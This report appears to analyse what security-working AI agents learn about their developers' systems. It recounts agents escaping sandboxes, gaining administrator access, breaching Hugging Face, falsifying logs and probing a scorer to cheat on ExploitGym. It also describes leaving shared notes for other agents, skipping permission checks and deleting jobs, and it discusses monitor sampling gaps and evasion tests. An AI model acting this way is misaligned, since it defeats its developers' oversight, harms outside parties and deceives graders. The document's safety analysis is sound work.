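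On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude found the faulty image-handling code and noticed that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images. It traced these requests to about 200 accounts, then found that someone had created roughly 4,000 similar accounts in the same period, most of which had never sent a request. It concluded that the real problem was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed an ordinary bug report. Claude did the job better than he would have, and it moved from one error message to the company's customer accounts in a handful of queries. Neither an investigator who follows the evidence nor a developer who writes the access rules can know in advance which systems the evidence will lead to.

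Claude is much weaker at explaining causes. Anthropic's servers save intermediate results in a cache so they don't have to reprocess a whole conversation for every new word. When they lose the cache, they have to redo a lot of work at once, and requests and errors rise together. Claude concluded that there were too many requests and that Anthropic needed more servers, a mistake Palcuie corrected six or seven times. Adding the correction to Claude's instructions fixed that case, he says, but Claude still confuses correlation with cause in others.

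Palcuie also finds that Claude's post-mortems settle on a single cause too quickly, and calls them an "80% story" that people should check before sharing. For instance, nobody wrote down why a team never tested its backup database, so Claude can't include the reason. Palcuie now has Claude mark uncertain points for a person to resolve.

These failures reduce what a misaligned model could do with its knowledge. A model that misreads why a system failed would also be bad at predicting how sabotage would affect it. The failures matter less for exfiltration, where the useful facts are mostly about what exists and what connects to what. Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering such facts. Newer models may also be better at finding causes.

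The gap between what people and agents know could also narrow because people come to know less. Palcuie worries that engineers will lose their skills if AI handles the easy incidents, since they learn a system by repairing it. The developer could then lose the unwritten knowledge that protects it from its agents.

### Where the weights are

None of the accounts of the Defense Factory, CLUE or the alert agent describes the agents seeing how the company stores its model weights. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected models' weights to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI doesn't say whether any agent took part. A careful company would keep quiet about its agents' access whether or not they had any, so the silence is weak evidence either way.

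Palcuie's files do support one inference, which is that a Claude instance that knows the path of a request also knows roughly which group of machines has the weights, because the machines that answer customers' requests have to hold a working copy. The instance might still not know what protects that copy or where Anthropic keeps the weights of unreleased models.

In the table, *documented* means that a company has described its agents reading or producing this kind of knowledge. *Inferred* means that the agents probably gain it from what they read, and *undisclosed* means that the published accounts don't show whether they do. Knowledge of blind spots is marked *inferred* throughout because the companies describe what their agents look at but say little about what the agents could learn about the monitoring from it. The last row covers ordinary coding, for comparison.

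| Job | Layout | Unfixed weaknesses | Blind spots | Weights and their protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening: OpenAI's Defense Factory | Documented: agents build the inventory | Documented: agents confirm flaws and check repairs | Inferred from system settings | Undisclosed |
| Hardening: OpenAI's research environment | Documented: agents found paths to the internet | Documented: agents escaped virtual machines | Inferred from tests of the controls | Undisclosed |
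| Monitoring: Anthropic's CLUE | Documented: agents read logs and code | Inferred from code and staff messages | Inferred from dismissed alerts | Undisclosed |
| Monitoring: OpenAI's review of coding agents | Inferred from the sessions | Inferred from the sessions | Inferred from the cases it must judge | Undisclosed |
| Incident response: Claude at Anthropic | Documented: engineers describe it in files | Documented for faults that await a repair | Inferred from what the logs lack | Rough location inferred, protection undisclosed |
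| Ordinary coding at OpenAI | Inferred from access to company systems | Inferred from code | Inferred from the safeguards' code | Undisclosed |

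## What AI models learned about OpenAI's systems without a security job

The best-documented case of AI models without a security job learning about their developer's systems is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most of the models involved were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted them to attack only that program, but they learned enough about the surrounding network to take over part of it.

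### Notes on a software server

The trouble began when agents could not complete their tasks. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that, during a training run on May 8, needed files from the internet for a spreadsheet task but had no internet access. It tried to get out through Artifactory, the internal server from which agents installed software. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On May 12, an agent in another run needed a missing database and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the database. By the next day, more agents had found such notes and were writing their own. They could write to the server without breaking in because OpenAI had given them a shared credential for installing software.

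By May 26 agents had found a way to make Artifactory contact the internet for them, partly with help from the notes. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the notes and saw forbidden internet access at about the same time. On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym run discovered a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, gained administrator rights and created two administrator accounts. Over the next eight days they used this access to run commands on the server and shared the results, along with further credentials, in their notes.

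### Three alerts

On June 27 a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, an attempt to open many network connections to see which ones answer. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the episode as one of several missed warnings.

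The second alert came on July 5, after the agents' heavy traffic had crashed Artifactory. This time responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline. The rebuilt server went online on July 6 and no longer gave new jobs the shared credential. Rebuilding it also erased the notes, although that was not the purpose. The leaders of this response did not know how agents had been using the notes, though other staff had seen this use in May and June.

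Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8 (UTC), agents were back on the internet, and by that evening they were leaving notes again. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. On July 13 they also regained administrator rights over Artifactory and listed its users, groups and permissions. OpenAI reports no alert from those days. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. On July 17 OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected its own data.

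At 12:03 on July 19, the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and became administrators of a cluster in the research environment. They read the secrets two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so a faster shutdown would probably have stopped them from doing so.

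Responders continued containment on July 20, removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabling 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The same day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same intruder.

### What the agents knew

The agents learned most about how OpenAI's systems were laid out. They found out that Artifactory could reach the internet, who its users were, which machine it ran on, and where the surrounding cloud systems kept their secrets. OpenClaw, the agent that AISI tested, also learned a lot about its surroundings without a security job, but AISI had told it to explore, whereas OpenAI's agents explored because they were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their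 notes came from those 198. The agents explored Hugging Face's systems in much the same way. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things".

They also found weaknesses, including several in Artifactory that its maker did not know about. On July 19, they used a Linux flaw that was already public to get out of Artifactory's container and onto the machine beneath it.

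There is little evidence that the agents knew the blind spots in OpenAI's monitoring. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to July 13. The agents often thought about how to get past an automated check that blocked their next step, but rarely about hiding from people. The investigators found no long-term plan to stay hidden.

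Many agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they expected an automated scorer to read them. They could edit some logs but usually realised that those logs didn't matter. They also learned to make a command appear to return false output. At least 96 transcripts contain such output, all of it in small, obvious tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless OpenAI means different logs.

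### Discovering a layout and being given one

Agents reached the internet 14 days after the first request for help and got administrator rights over Artifactory 31 days after that. A single determined intruder would probably have been faster. These agents worked in separate runs on different tasks, and most were not trying to map anything. After the rebuild, agents reached the internet about three hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues studied, and they had administrator rights again within six days. By then OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, some for days.

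A defensive agent taking an inventory would probably have noted early that Artifactory could contact the internet and that many jobs shared one credential. An attacker with that inventory would have had less need for a port sweep. The June 27 alert is evidence that exploration exposes an intruder, which the experiments on practice networks could not provide because they had no active defenders. But the alert did not stop the run, so avoiding it would have gained the agents nothing.

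The other two alerts are harder to interpret. The volume of the agents' activity on the server caused the crash before the July 5 alert, and a map might have reduced that activity. The July 19 alert could have come from agents trying out accounts or using ones they already understood, and OpenAI does not say which. Over the whole period, OpenAI went weeks at a time without stopping agents that had no inside view of its monitoring, so a map would have reduced their exposure mainly if OpenAI had acted on its alerts faster.

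A map would not have shown them the unknown flaws in Artifactory either, because no backlog can list a flaw that nobody has found. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) stressed that models can find new ways through real systems without seeing the source code. The Linux flaw, however, was already public but still present on OpenAI's machine, so an agent that tracked missing patches could have known about it in advance.

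The most damaging thing the agents didn't know was how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

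Agents spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked. Some agreed to finish their tasks early and leave behind scripts that would report to the others when the scorer ran. The most that Wijk and colleagues could confirm the agents learned was the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. An agent with permission to read OpenAI's evaluation code could have looked up the whole procedure in minutes.

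This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first said that the models were looking for the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly looking for information about the scorer. Inside knowledge makes an attack easier, but if the models had known more about OpenAI's systems, they would have had much less reason to attack another company, even though they would still have cheated on the test.

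### What outlasted a single run

Artifactory kept the notes after the agents that wrote them had finished. On July 8, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board and asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes. PHASEONE10841 sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent read that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of source code, so it decided not to repeat the work. It later coordinated hundreds of other agents.

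This is the closest public example of an attacker starting from another agent's notes, although that agent was also an attacker. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The notes were useful even within a single run, because the system sometimes reset an agent's workspace, which also returned its memory to an earlier state. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember.

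Shared notes spread mistakes as well. The false belief about the scorer passed from agent to agent. Another agent wrongly predicted when the next resets would come and persuaded others to rush their plans. A defender's notes would probably contain fewer such errors, because a defender can check its guesses against the real settings.

The agents' access also outlasted the runs in which they gained it. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model, which had no reported part in the Hugging Face break-in, found key material and code that earlier agents had left on Artifactory, where anyone who could reach the server could read them. They used these to create a new administrator credential. The earlier agents had stolen the key on July 13, so the later ones did not have to repeat the theft. Deleting the accounts that agents had created would not have ended this access, because anyone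 with the key could create another account.

### Did training preserve the knowledge?

Erasing the notes on July 6 stopped the agents from using them, but only for two days. OpenAI says the agents that found the new channel came from a model it had trained while the old message board and internet access existed. The model may therefore have stored information about the old channel in its weights, but OpenAI's statement does not establish this.

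Training could have preserved a fact, such as that OpenAI's software server accepts notes. It could also have preserved a habit, such as looking for shared storage and other agents when a task seems impossible. Only the fact would be situational knowledge, because the model would bring the habit to any company's network.

OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on. Some of this probing earned rewards, which would have reinforced it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks these habits probably made the model more likely to think of a message board during the tests.

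The July transcripts look more like discovery than memory. PHASEONE10841 first wondered whether Artifactory contained anything useful, then found that it could create folders there. It did not think of using the folders' names to ask other agents for help until seven hours later, after deciding that its task was impossible. It did not know that agents had started a smaller message board elsewhere on the server several hours earlier. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents that came across the new board often reacted with great excitement.

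This is evidence against a remembered fact, but it is not conclusive. The rebuild had closed some of the old routes, so a model that remembered them might still have had to search. A model's written reasoning also does not mention everything that influences the model. But memory isn't needed to explain why the notes returned. An agent had thought of leaving one in May, when there was no message board to learn from. In July, far more agents were running, and many of them had impossible tasks and access to the same server.

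If OpenAI still has saved versions of the model from before and after the training window, it could use them to test the explanations. It could run each version in a sealed copy of the old environment and in an unfamiliar one with a different server. If the later version found a channel faster only in the familiar environment, it had probably learned facts about OpenAI's systems. If it was faster in both, it had learned a habit. Nobody has published such a test. OpenAI has restricted access to the main model, and the outside investigators could not run it.

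### Did the agents take any weights?

OpenAI has not reported that agents copied model weights, but it has not said it ruled this out. Its technical report mentions weights only where the company describes locking them down after the incident. OpenAI says in the report that the incident had no impact on customer data, but it makes no similar statement about weights.

It seems unlikely that the agents stole model weights. The report lists in detail what they took from Hugging Face, and it would probably have mentioned stolen weights. According to OpenAI's summary, the cluster the agents controlled supported its virtual machines, the isolated computers that carry out a model's commands. The models presumably run elsewhere. Weights are also far larger than the biggest single file the report describes agents taking, which was 731 megabytes.

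How close the models came to the weights remains uncertain. OpenAI has not said what all of the 956 secrets opened, or whether any of them protected weights. The outside investigators cannot settle this because their agreement excluded the extent of the break-in and the events after July 13. The case shows that models can gain administrator control of part of their developer's infrastructure without a security job, but not that they can find the weights or get them out.

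### Different aims and fewer safeguards

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face at its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not check the classifications closely. The 66 are relevant to understanding a misaligned model because they wanted access that might be useful later, even though their final aim was only to pass a test.

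A model trying to escape would look for different things and might be much more careful. These agents crashed a server and left tens of thousands of messages behind, so they are a poor guide to how long a model trying to stay hidden would take or how many alerts it would set off.

OpenAI also ran the tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and without the instructions it gives to models in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the instructions and supporting software of its Codex coding tool could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. A defensive agent would normally have such instructions, so it might be much less likely to misuse what it knows. But it might still have to work without the filters, because they can block legitimate security work. They hindered the outside investigation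 until OpenAI turned them off.

### What OpenAI left out

Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents and that its technical report, unlike Hugging Face's, contains no code. She also writes that the report leaves out the agents' messages, although it quotes the May 12 note and OpenAI's accompanying summary prints several more. OpenAI has not published what the agents wrote down about its internal network. This is a more serious gap for judging what they knew, because a reader cannot tell whether their notes amounted to a usable map or only fragments.

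The public has only OpenAI's account of the events of July 19. OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators could cover and was able to remove non-public information from their report. The investigators write that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. More may come out in court or from regulators. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI.

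### The investigators' own agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators could not read them all. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models used in the attack. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on it. Between them, the investigating agents read what the attackers had written about Artifactory, the message board and the ways around OpenAI's controls.

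Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the model had misled them. They did not notice it lying, but it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacker had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the agent summarising the episode did not make the deception clear. The investigators asked a second agent to review the summary, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too alarming. They still judged that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

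## Ways to limit what a defensive AI learns, and what they cost

Wijk and colleagues had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack they were studying. A developer that depends on a model it doesn't fully trust can reduce the danger by keeping knowledge from the model, or by building defences that hold even if the model has that knowledge. Withholding knowledge mostly makes the model worse at defending, and stronger defences slow down everyone who works behind them.

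### Withholding knowledge

The simplest way to limit what an agent learns is to give it a narrow role. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, describes agents that do exactly one thing for the business, such as incident response, and have only the access it requires. Such an agent learns little about the layout beyond its job, and may never find out where the weights are. A narrow role does less to hide blind spots, since an agent that only reads logs can still notice what they leave out. It also doesn't stop an agent from asking others for information. Anthropic's alert agent, which had three permissions, asked another agent for a fix. The drawback of a narrow role is that the agent can't investigate beyond its access.

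A developer can also divide the work by component, so that one agent looks after the login service and another storage. Each agent learns its own component's weaknesses but not how those weaknesses connect to others. The drawback is that nobody may notice a route that runs through several components. For example, an agent that saw only one step of the five-step route through AISI's platform might not have recognised that step as a problem.

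Without persistent memory, an agent can't carry any of the four kinds of knowledge from one task to the next, though it can still learn a lot during one long investigation. It also has to repeat work, which the Defense Factory avoids by keeping its map between runs. The protection can also be brief, as it was when OpenAI erased the notes on Artifactory. A developer could instead delete only some knowledge, such as instructions for triggering a flaw, which have little defensive use once somebody has confirmed the repair on every machine. The developer could keep records of how a service normally behaves, since these can help a defender for years.

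Keeping security records out of training data prevents the most lasting leaks, those into the model's weights, and can cover all four kinds of knowledge. However, the model then cannot learn from the company's own past incidents, which are probably the most relevant examples. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Mythos Preview, withheld some security details for this reason. Anthropic's monitoring had gaps that a model could in principle predict, and there were simple ways to disable it. The company described these weaknesses only in an unredacted version, to keep them out of future search results and training data. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, the model did not name them. This is some evidence that it did not know them, although a model that knew and wanted to hide it would have responded the same way.

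Some tools can give an AI the result of a check without revealing much about the system. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes automatic tests of security rules. For example, a test can check that two machines meant to be kept apart can't exchange traffic. An agent that sees only "pass" or "fail" can correct its code without reading the firewall's settings, so this mainly protects information about the network's layout. It could also protect information about blind spots if the developer tested its alarms the same way. But the agent can't tell from "fail" alone what went wrong, so repairs take more attempts.

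How much such a tool hides depends on who chooses the questions. An agent that could ask about any ordered pair of machines could map a network of 20 machines with 380 questions. With 2,000 machines it would need almost four million, and somebody would probably notice that many questions. If engineers choose the tests in advance, the agent learns only about the connections those tests cover. Anthropic uses its tests to catch mistakes and malice in new code, and it does not report how much they hide from Claude.

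### One intrusion, three services

Limiting what a defensive AI learns conflicts with what developers say about their best security agents. Anthropic, for example, lets CLUE choose where to search for context. A hypothetical case shows what a defender might lose without that context.

Suppose an intruder has an engineer's password. Three services each record one odd event:

| Time | Service | Event | Innocent explanation |
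|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Code review | The engineer's account logs in from a new laptop | The old laptop broke |
| 02:25 | Build | The account starts a job without an approved code change | The engineer is testing something |
| 02:40 | Storage | The job's own account reads saved models that it has not opened for three months | Somebody is comparing old versions |

Suppose also that one in 10,000 such sequences is an intrusion, and that each event is 20 times as common in an intrusion as in ordinary work. An agent that sees only one event should put the chance of an intrusion at about 1 in 500, and will probably close the alert. If the events are otherwise independent, an agent that sees all three can multiply the three factors of 20 to get 8,000, which raises the chance to 44%, high enough that it should wake somebody up.

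By then, the agent with the full view has also learned a complete route to the weights: engineers' accounts can start build jobs, these jobs run under a separate account, and that account can read saved models. It may also have found a monitoring gap, such as a storage service that records who reads a file but not where the copy goes.

If the developer uses a separate agent for each service, no agent knows the whole route. The code-review agent knows about the laptop. The build agent knows that the engineer's account started the job, but not what the job's account can open. The storage agent knows that the job's account read the saved models, but not who was using it. However, the storage agent still knows where the models are and which accounts can read them, and it can notice the blind spot. The developer could replace the names of storage areas with codes, but then the agent might treat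 the theft of a model like the theft of an unimportant file.

The split also makes the response worse. The code-review agent could lock the engineer's account, but the job might keep running. The storage agent could block the job's account, but that would also stop every other build that uses the account. To stop only the intruder's job, somebody has to know that it came from the suspicious login.

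An ordinary program could recover some of the lost detection. Each agent would send it a score and the names of the accounts involved, and the program would combine the scores of linked accounts and alert a person when the total was high. In this case, the build agent would have to report that the two accounts were linked. Like MulVAL, such a program finds only what somebody foresaw, so it would probably have missed the fraud that Claude found on New Year's Eve. The three agents would also have to be unable to share information with each other, whereas Anthropic's agents now routinely message each other.

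The split is less likely to justify its drawbacks if a misaligned agent could easily map the infrastructure itself without setting off alarms. Withholding details of the monitoring is probably a better tradeoff, because an agent can investigate most alerts without a list of what the company doesn't record.

### Using a different model

A developer could also give the full view to a model that it has less reason to fear. Anthropic already does something similar in its monitoring. It says the older Opus 4.6 checked the work of Mythos Preview.

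An older model has a longer record of ordinary use and is less able to exploit what it learns, but being less capable also makes it a worse defender. Opus 4.6 did far worse than Mythos Preview in the Firefox tests, so it might dismiss a flaw that a newer attacker could use. It would still learn whatever the job required about the layout, weaknesses and blind spots, and where the weights are if the job involved them. A newer model could then learn this from the older model's notes. Anthropic also considers whether a previous Claude model with inside information could poison a newer model's training data with instructions for getting past the safeguards, but thinks this very unlikely.

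A model from another developer would learn the same facts about the network. But its own weights would normally be elsewhere, so the knowledge would not help it copy itself out. It could still sabotage the company or help one of the company's own models escape. If it ran on the other developer's servers, the company would be sending its logs to a competitor, revealing much of the network's layout. Running an open-weight model on the company's own machines would avoid this, though The Decoder's report on cyber tests put such models about four months behind the frontier.

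METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends using several different models for important reviews, to reduce the risk that models collude or that one model misses something important. METR also notes that a prompt that makes Claude misbehave might work on the monitors too. These are good reasons for variety, but METR reports no test of how independent different developers' models are. Those models learn from much of the same public text, so they may share some faults.

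### Making the knowledge insufficient

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests letting the agent learn how the defences work and making sure it still can't get past them. The best-known study of how to do this for model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It lists 38 ways to attack the weights and defines five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and setting up programmes against insider threats. These measures don't depend on keeping the network secret from the attacker.

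*Approval by several people* can protect the weights even from an agent that knows where they are and how the approval works. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. This delays legitimate work, a problem that matters most during an incident, and the protection depends on the approver paying attention. When Anthropic's coding agent asks employees to approve a command, their review seems weak against even simple attempts to make the command look relevant. Anthropic thinks this is because nearly all of these reviews turn up nothing malicious. Requests for access to weights are presumably rarer, so employees may check them more carefully. But an agent that responds to incidents would know what an urgent and reasonable request looks like.

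*Hardware-protected storage* makes knowing where the weights are much less useful. An agent that finds an encrypted file cannot use it without the key, and secure hardware can withhold the key from unapproved software. However, a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Nevo and colleagues therefore recommend *confidential computing*, which keeps data inside a protected part of the hardware while the machine uses it, so that even an administrator should be unable to read it. This matters because agents can become administrators, as OpenAI's did on a research cluster in July. The drawback is that human responders can't easily look inside either, and researchers who need to study or change the weights have to work through approved software.

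*Caps on outbound traffic* limit how fast anyone can take the weights, though they do nothing to stop sabotage. Anthropic says its models' weights are several terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about 56 hours at 10 megabytes per second, and 23 days at one megabyte per second. Even an agent that knows the exact cap has to wait, and a daily check of unusual transfers would have many chances to catch it. But a developer sometimes has to move its weights between data centres, so it needs exceptions to the cap, and knowing the layout becomes useful again if it includes a route with no cap.

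*Checks whose live state the agent cannot see* protect against knowledge of blind spots. As in the inspector example, an agent may know how often people or monitors look at sessions like its own, provided it doesn't know whether they are looking now. In April, one of Anthropic's monitors read 25% of the actions from the most common agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. If an attack took 20 actions and the monitor sampled each independently, the chance of it reading at least one would be 99.7% at the higher rate and 3.9% at the lower one. (In practice, Anthropic's monitors often see many actions at once, and other monitors cover some of the same traffic.) Random sampling hides which actions the monitor reads, but not a large, stable difference between two kinds of traffic. Raising the lower rate would fix this, but it would take more computing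 and produce more false alarms for people to review. Anthropic's researchers were reading about 50 cases a week.

Barriers can also weaken gradually. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a generic AI developer using public documents. The documents describe access controls and sandboxes in some detail but do not identify who writes the policies these controls enforce. Code review checks changes one at a time, so it could miss the combined effect of many small ones. A defensive agent that recommends such changes could weaken a barrier without trying to cross it. Mythos Preview's lack of permission to manage Anthropic's access controls would make this harder.

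### OpenAI's safeguards for Astra

OpenAI combined both strategies for GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 7, lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of weights. Isolation and fewer tools reduce what the model can learn about the surrounding layout, while encryption protects the weights even if the model finds them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company encrypts *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved during training, and that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. OpenAI does not say in either document who holds the encryption keys or whether the protection continues while the model is running.

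Because of these measures, OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger runs for longer. OpenAI also warned customers that the extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence.

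Isolation can fail if it is set up incorrectly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems to a mistake in how an outside company's test environment was set up. To find such mistakes, Anthropic has pre-release models search its virtual machines for escape routes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. As with OpenAI's tests of its research environment, this search strengthens the barriers more than it helps the model only if the company repairs each flaw before the model can use it.

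OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's work as an agent, including its written reasoning, and can interrupt risky actions. In ordinary tests, Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. But it is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the internal monitors noticing. OpenAI therefore had a reason not to depend on monitoring alone.

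### What Anthropic assumed about Opus 4.6

In February, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". One reason it gave for the low risk was that it expected the model would not get "higher security permissions than a single insider without further safeguards". Instances can pass plans to each other through code or messages, but people and software monitor these channels. Anthropic also thought that if a dangerous plan spread to hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably see it in time to stop a catastrophe.

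The argument also depends on what the model knows. Anthropic writes that leaking weights undetected would take "considerable planning and knowledge of our systems", and that a saboteur would have to judge correctly how closely anyone was watching. Security work could teach a model about both the systems and the monitoring, and the report lists security among the uses of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic states four limitations of its safeguards:

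- A skilled person who tampered with the training data could give the model detailed instructions for getting around the safeguards.
- Anthropic made only a modest effort to check whether employees reliably report bad behaviour.
- Automatic monitors do not cover every internal use of the model, or any external use.
- Anthropic tested some of its monitors but did not test the whole process from start to finish.

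METR reviewed two versions of the report and agreed with the overall rating. It was confident in the rating partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its two main objections were that the model might recognise alignment tests and behave differently in them, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its coding agent's activity, up from about 10%. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review.

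On permissions, METR mostly agreed with Anthropic but thought Claude could probably look for exploits or ways to gain further access in far more places than any single employee could. METR removed this objection from its second review after Anthropic revised the report. The point still matters for defensive work. Even if each instance had no more access than one employee, a thousand instances working under different people's accounts could together see most of the company, and shared notes would combine what they saw.

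METR also noted in its first review that Anthropic's argument about coordination combined two claims: that somebody would catch a large spread of dangerous information, and that an uncaught one would not be catastrophic. The July incident at OpenAI exposed a third assumption, that a company which notices the spread will stop it. Staff there noticed the agents' notes in May, but agents were still using notes in July. OpenAI's monitoring differed from Anthropic's, so the incident doesn't show that Anthropic would have failed in the same way.

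### Stronger models and weaker assumptions

By April, Anthropic relied less on limited access. It wrote that Mythos Preview could attempt most of the harmful actions it considered, so limited access alone could not rule out any of the main routes to harm. The model also occasionally had relatively sensitive internal access. Anthropic kept the argument about coordination but acknowledged that models might use coded messages, find unmonitored channels or exchange plans on the open internet. It considered the remaining risk low. It also downgraded internal monitoring from a moderate to a weak safeguard against self-exfiltration.

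Anthropic admits in the same report that its monitoring relies significantly on "security by obscurity". This obscurity could matter a lot. In a test where a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, one monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy a human had devised. When a model generated the attacks, with varying amounts of detail about that strategy, the monitor scored 14 out of 15. So the model could not reliably exploit a weakness just by knowing about it, though a stronger model might do better. Anthropic is also confident that Mythos Preview would not find such attacks partly because the model has no feedback to learn from. An agent that helped tune the monitors would get that feedback.

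In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the new assessment, describes an agent working on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither Anthropic's logs nor its automatic monitoring covered the employee who had started the agent. Following outdated instructions, the agent launched more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but the monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

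All three assessments exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that Anthropic's weight security should stop. In February and April, Anthropic defined them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A defensive agent that could investigate alerts on the machines that run Claude would fit that definition. According to rud.is, Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet protect its weights against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.
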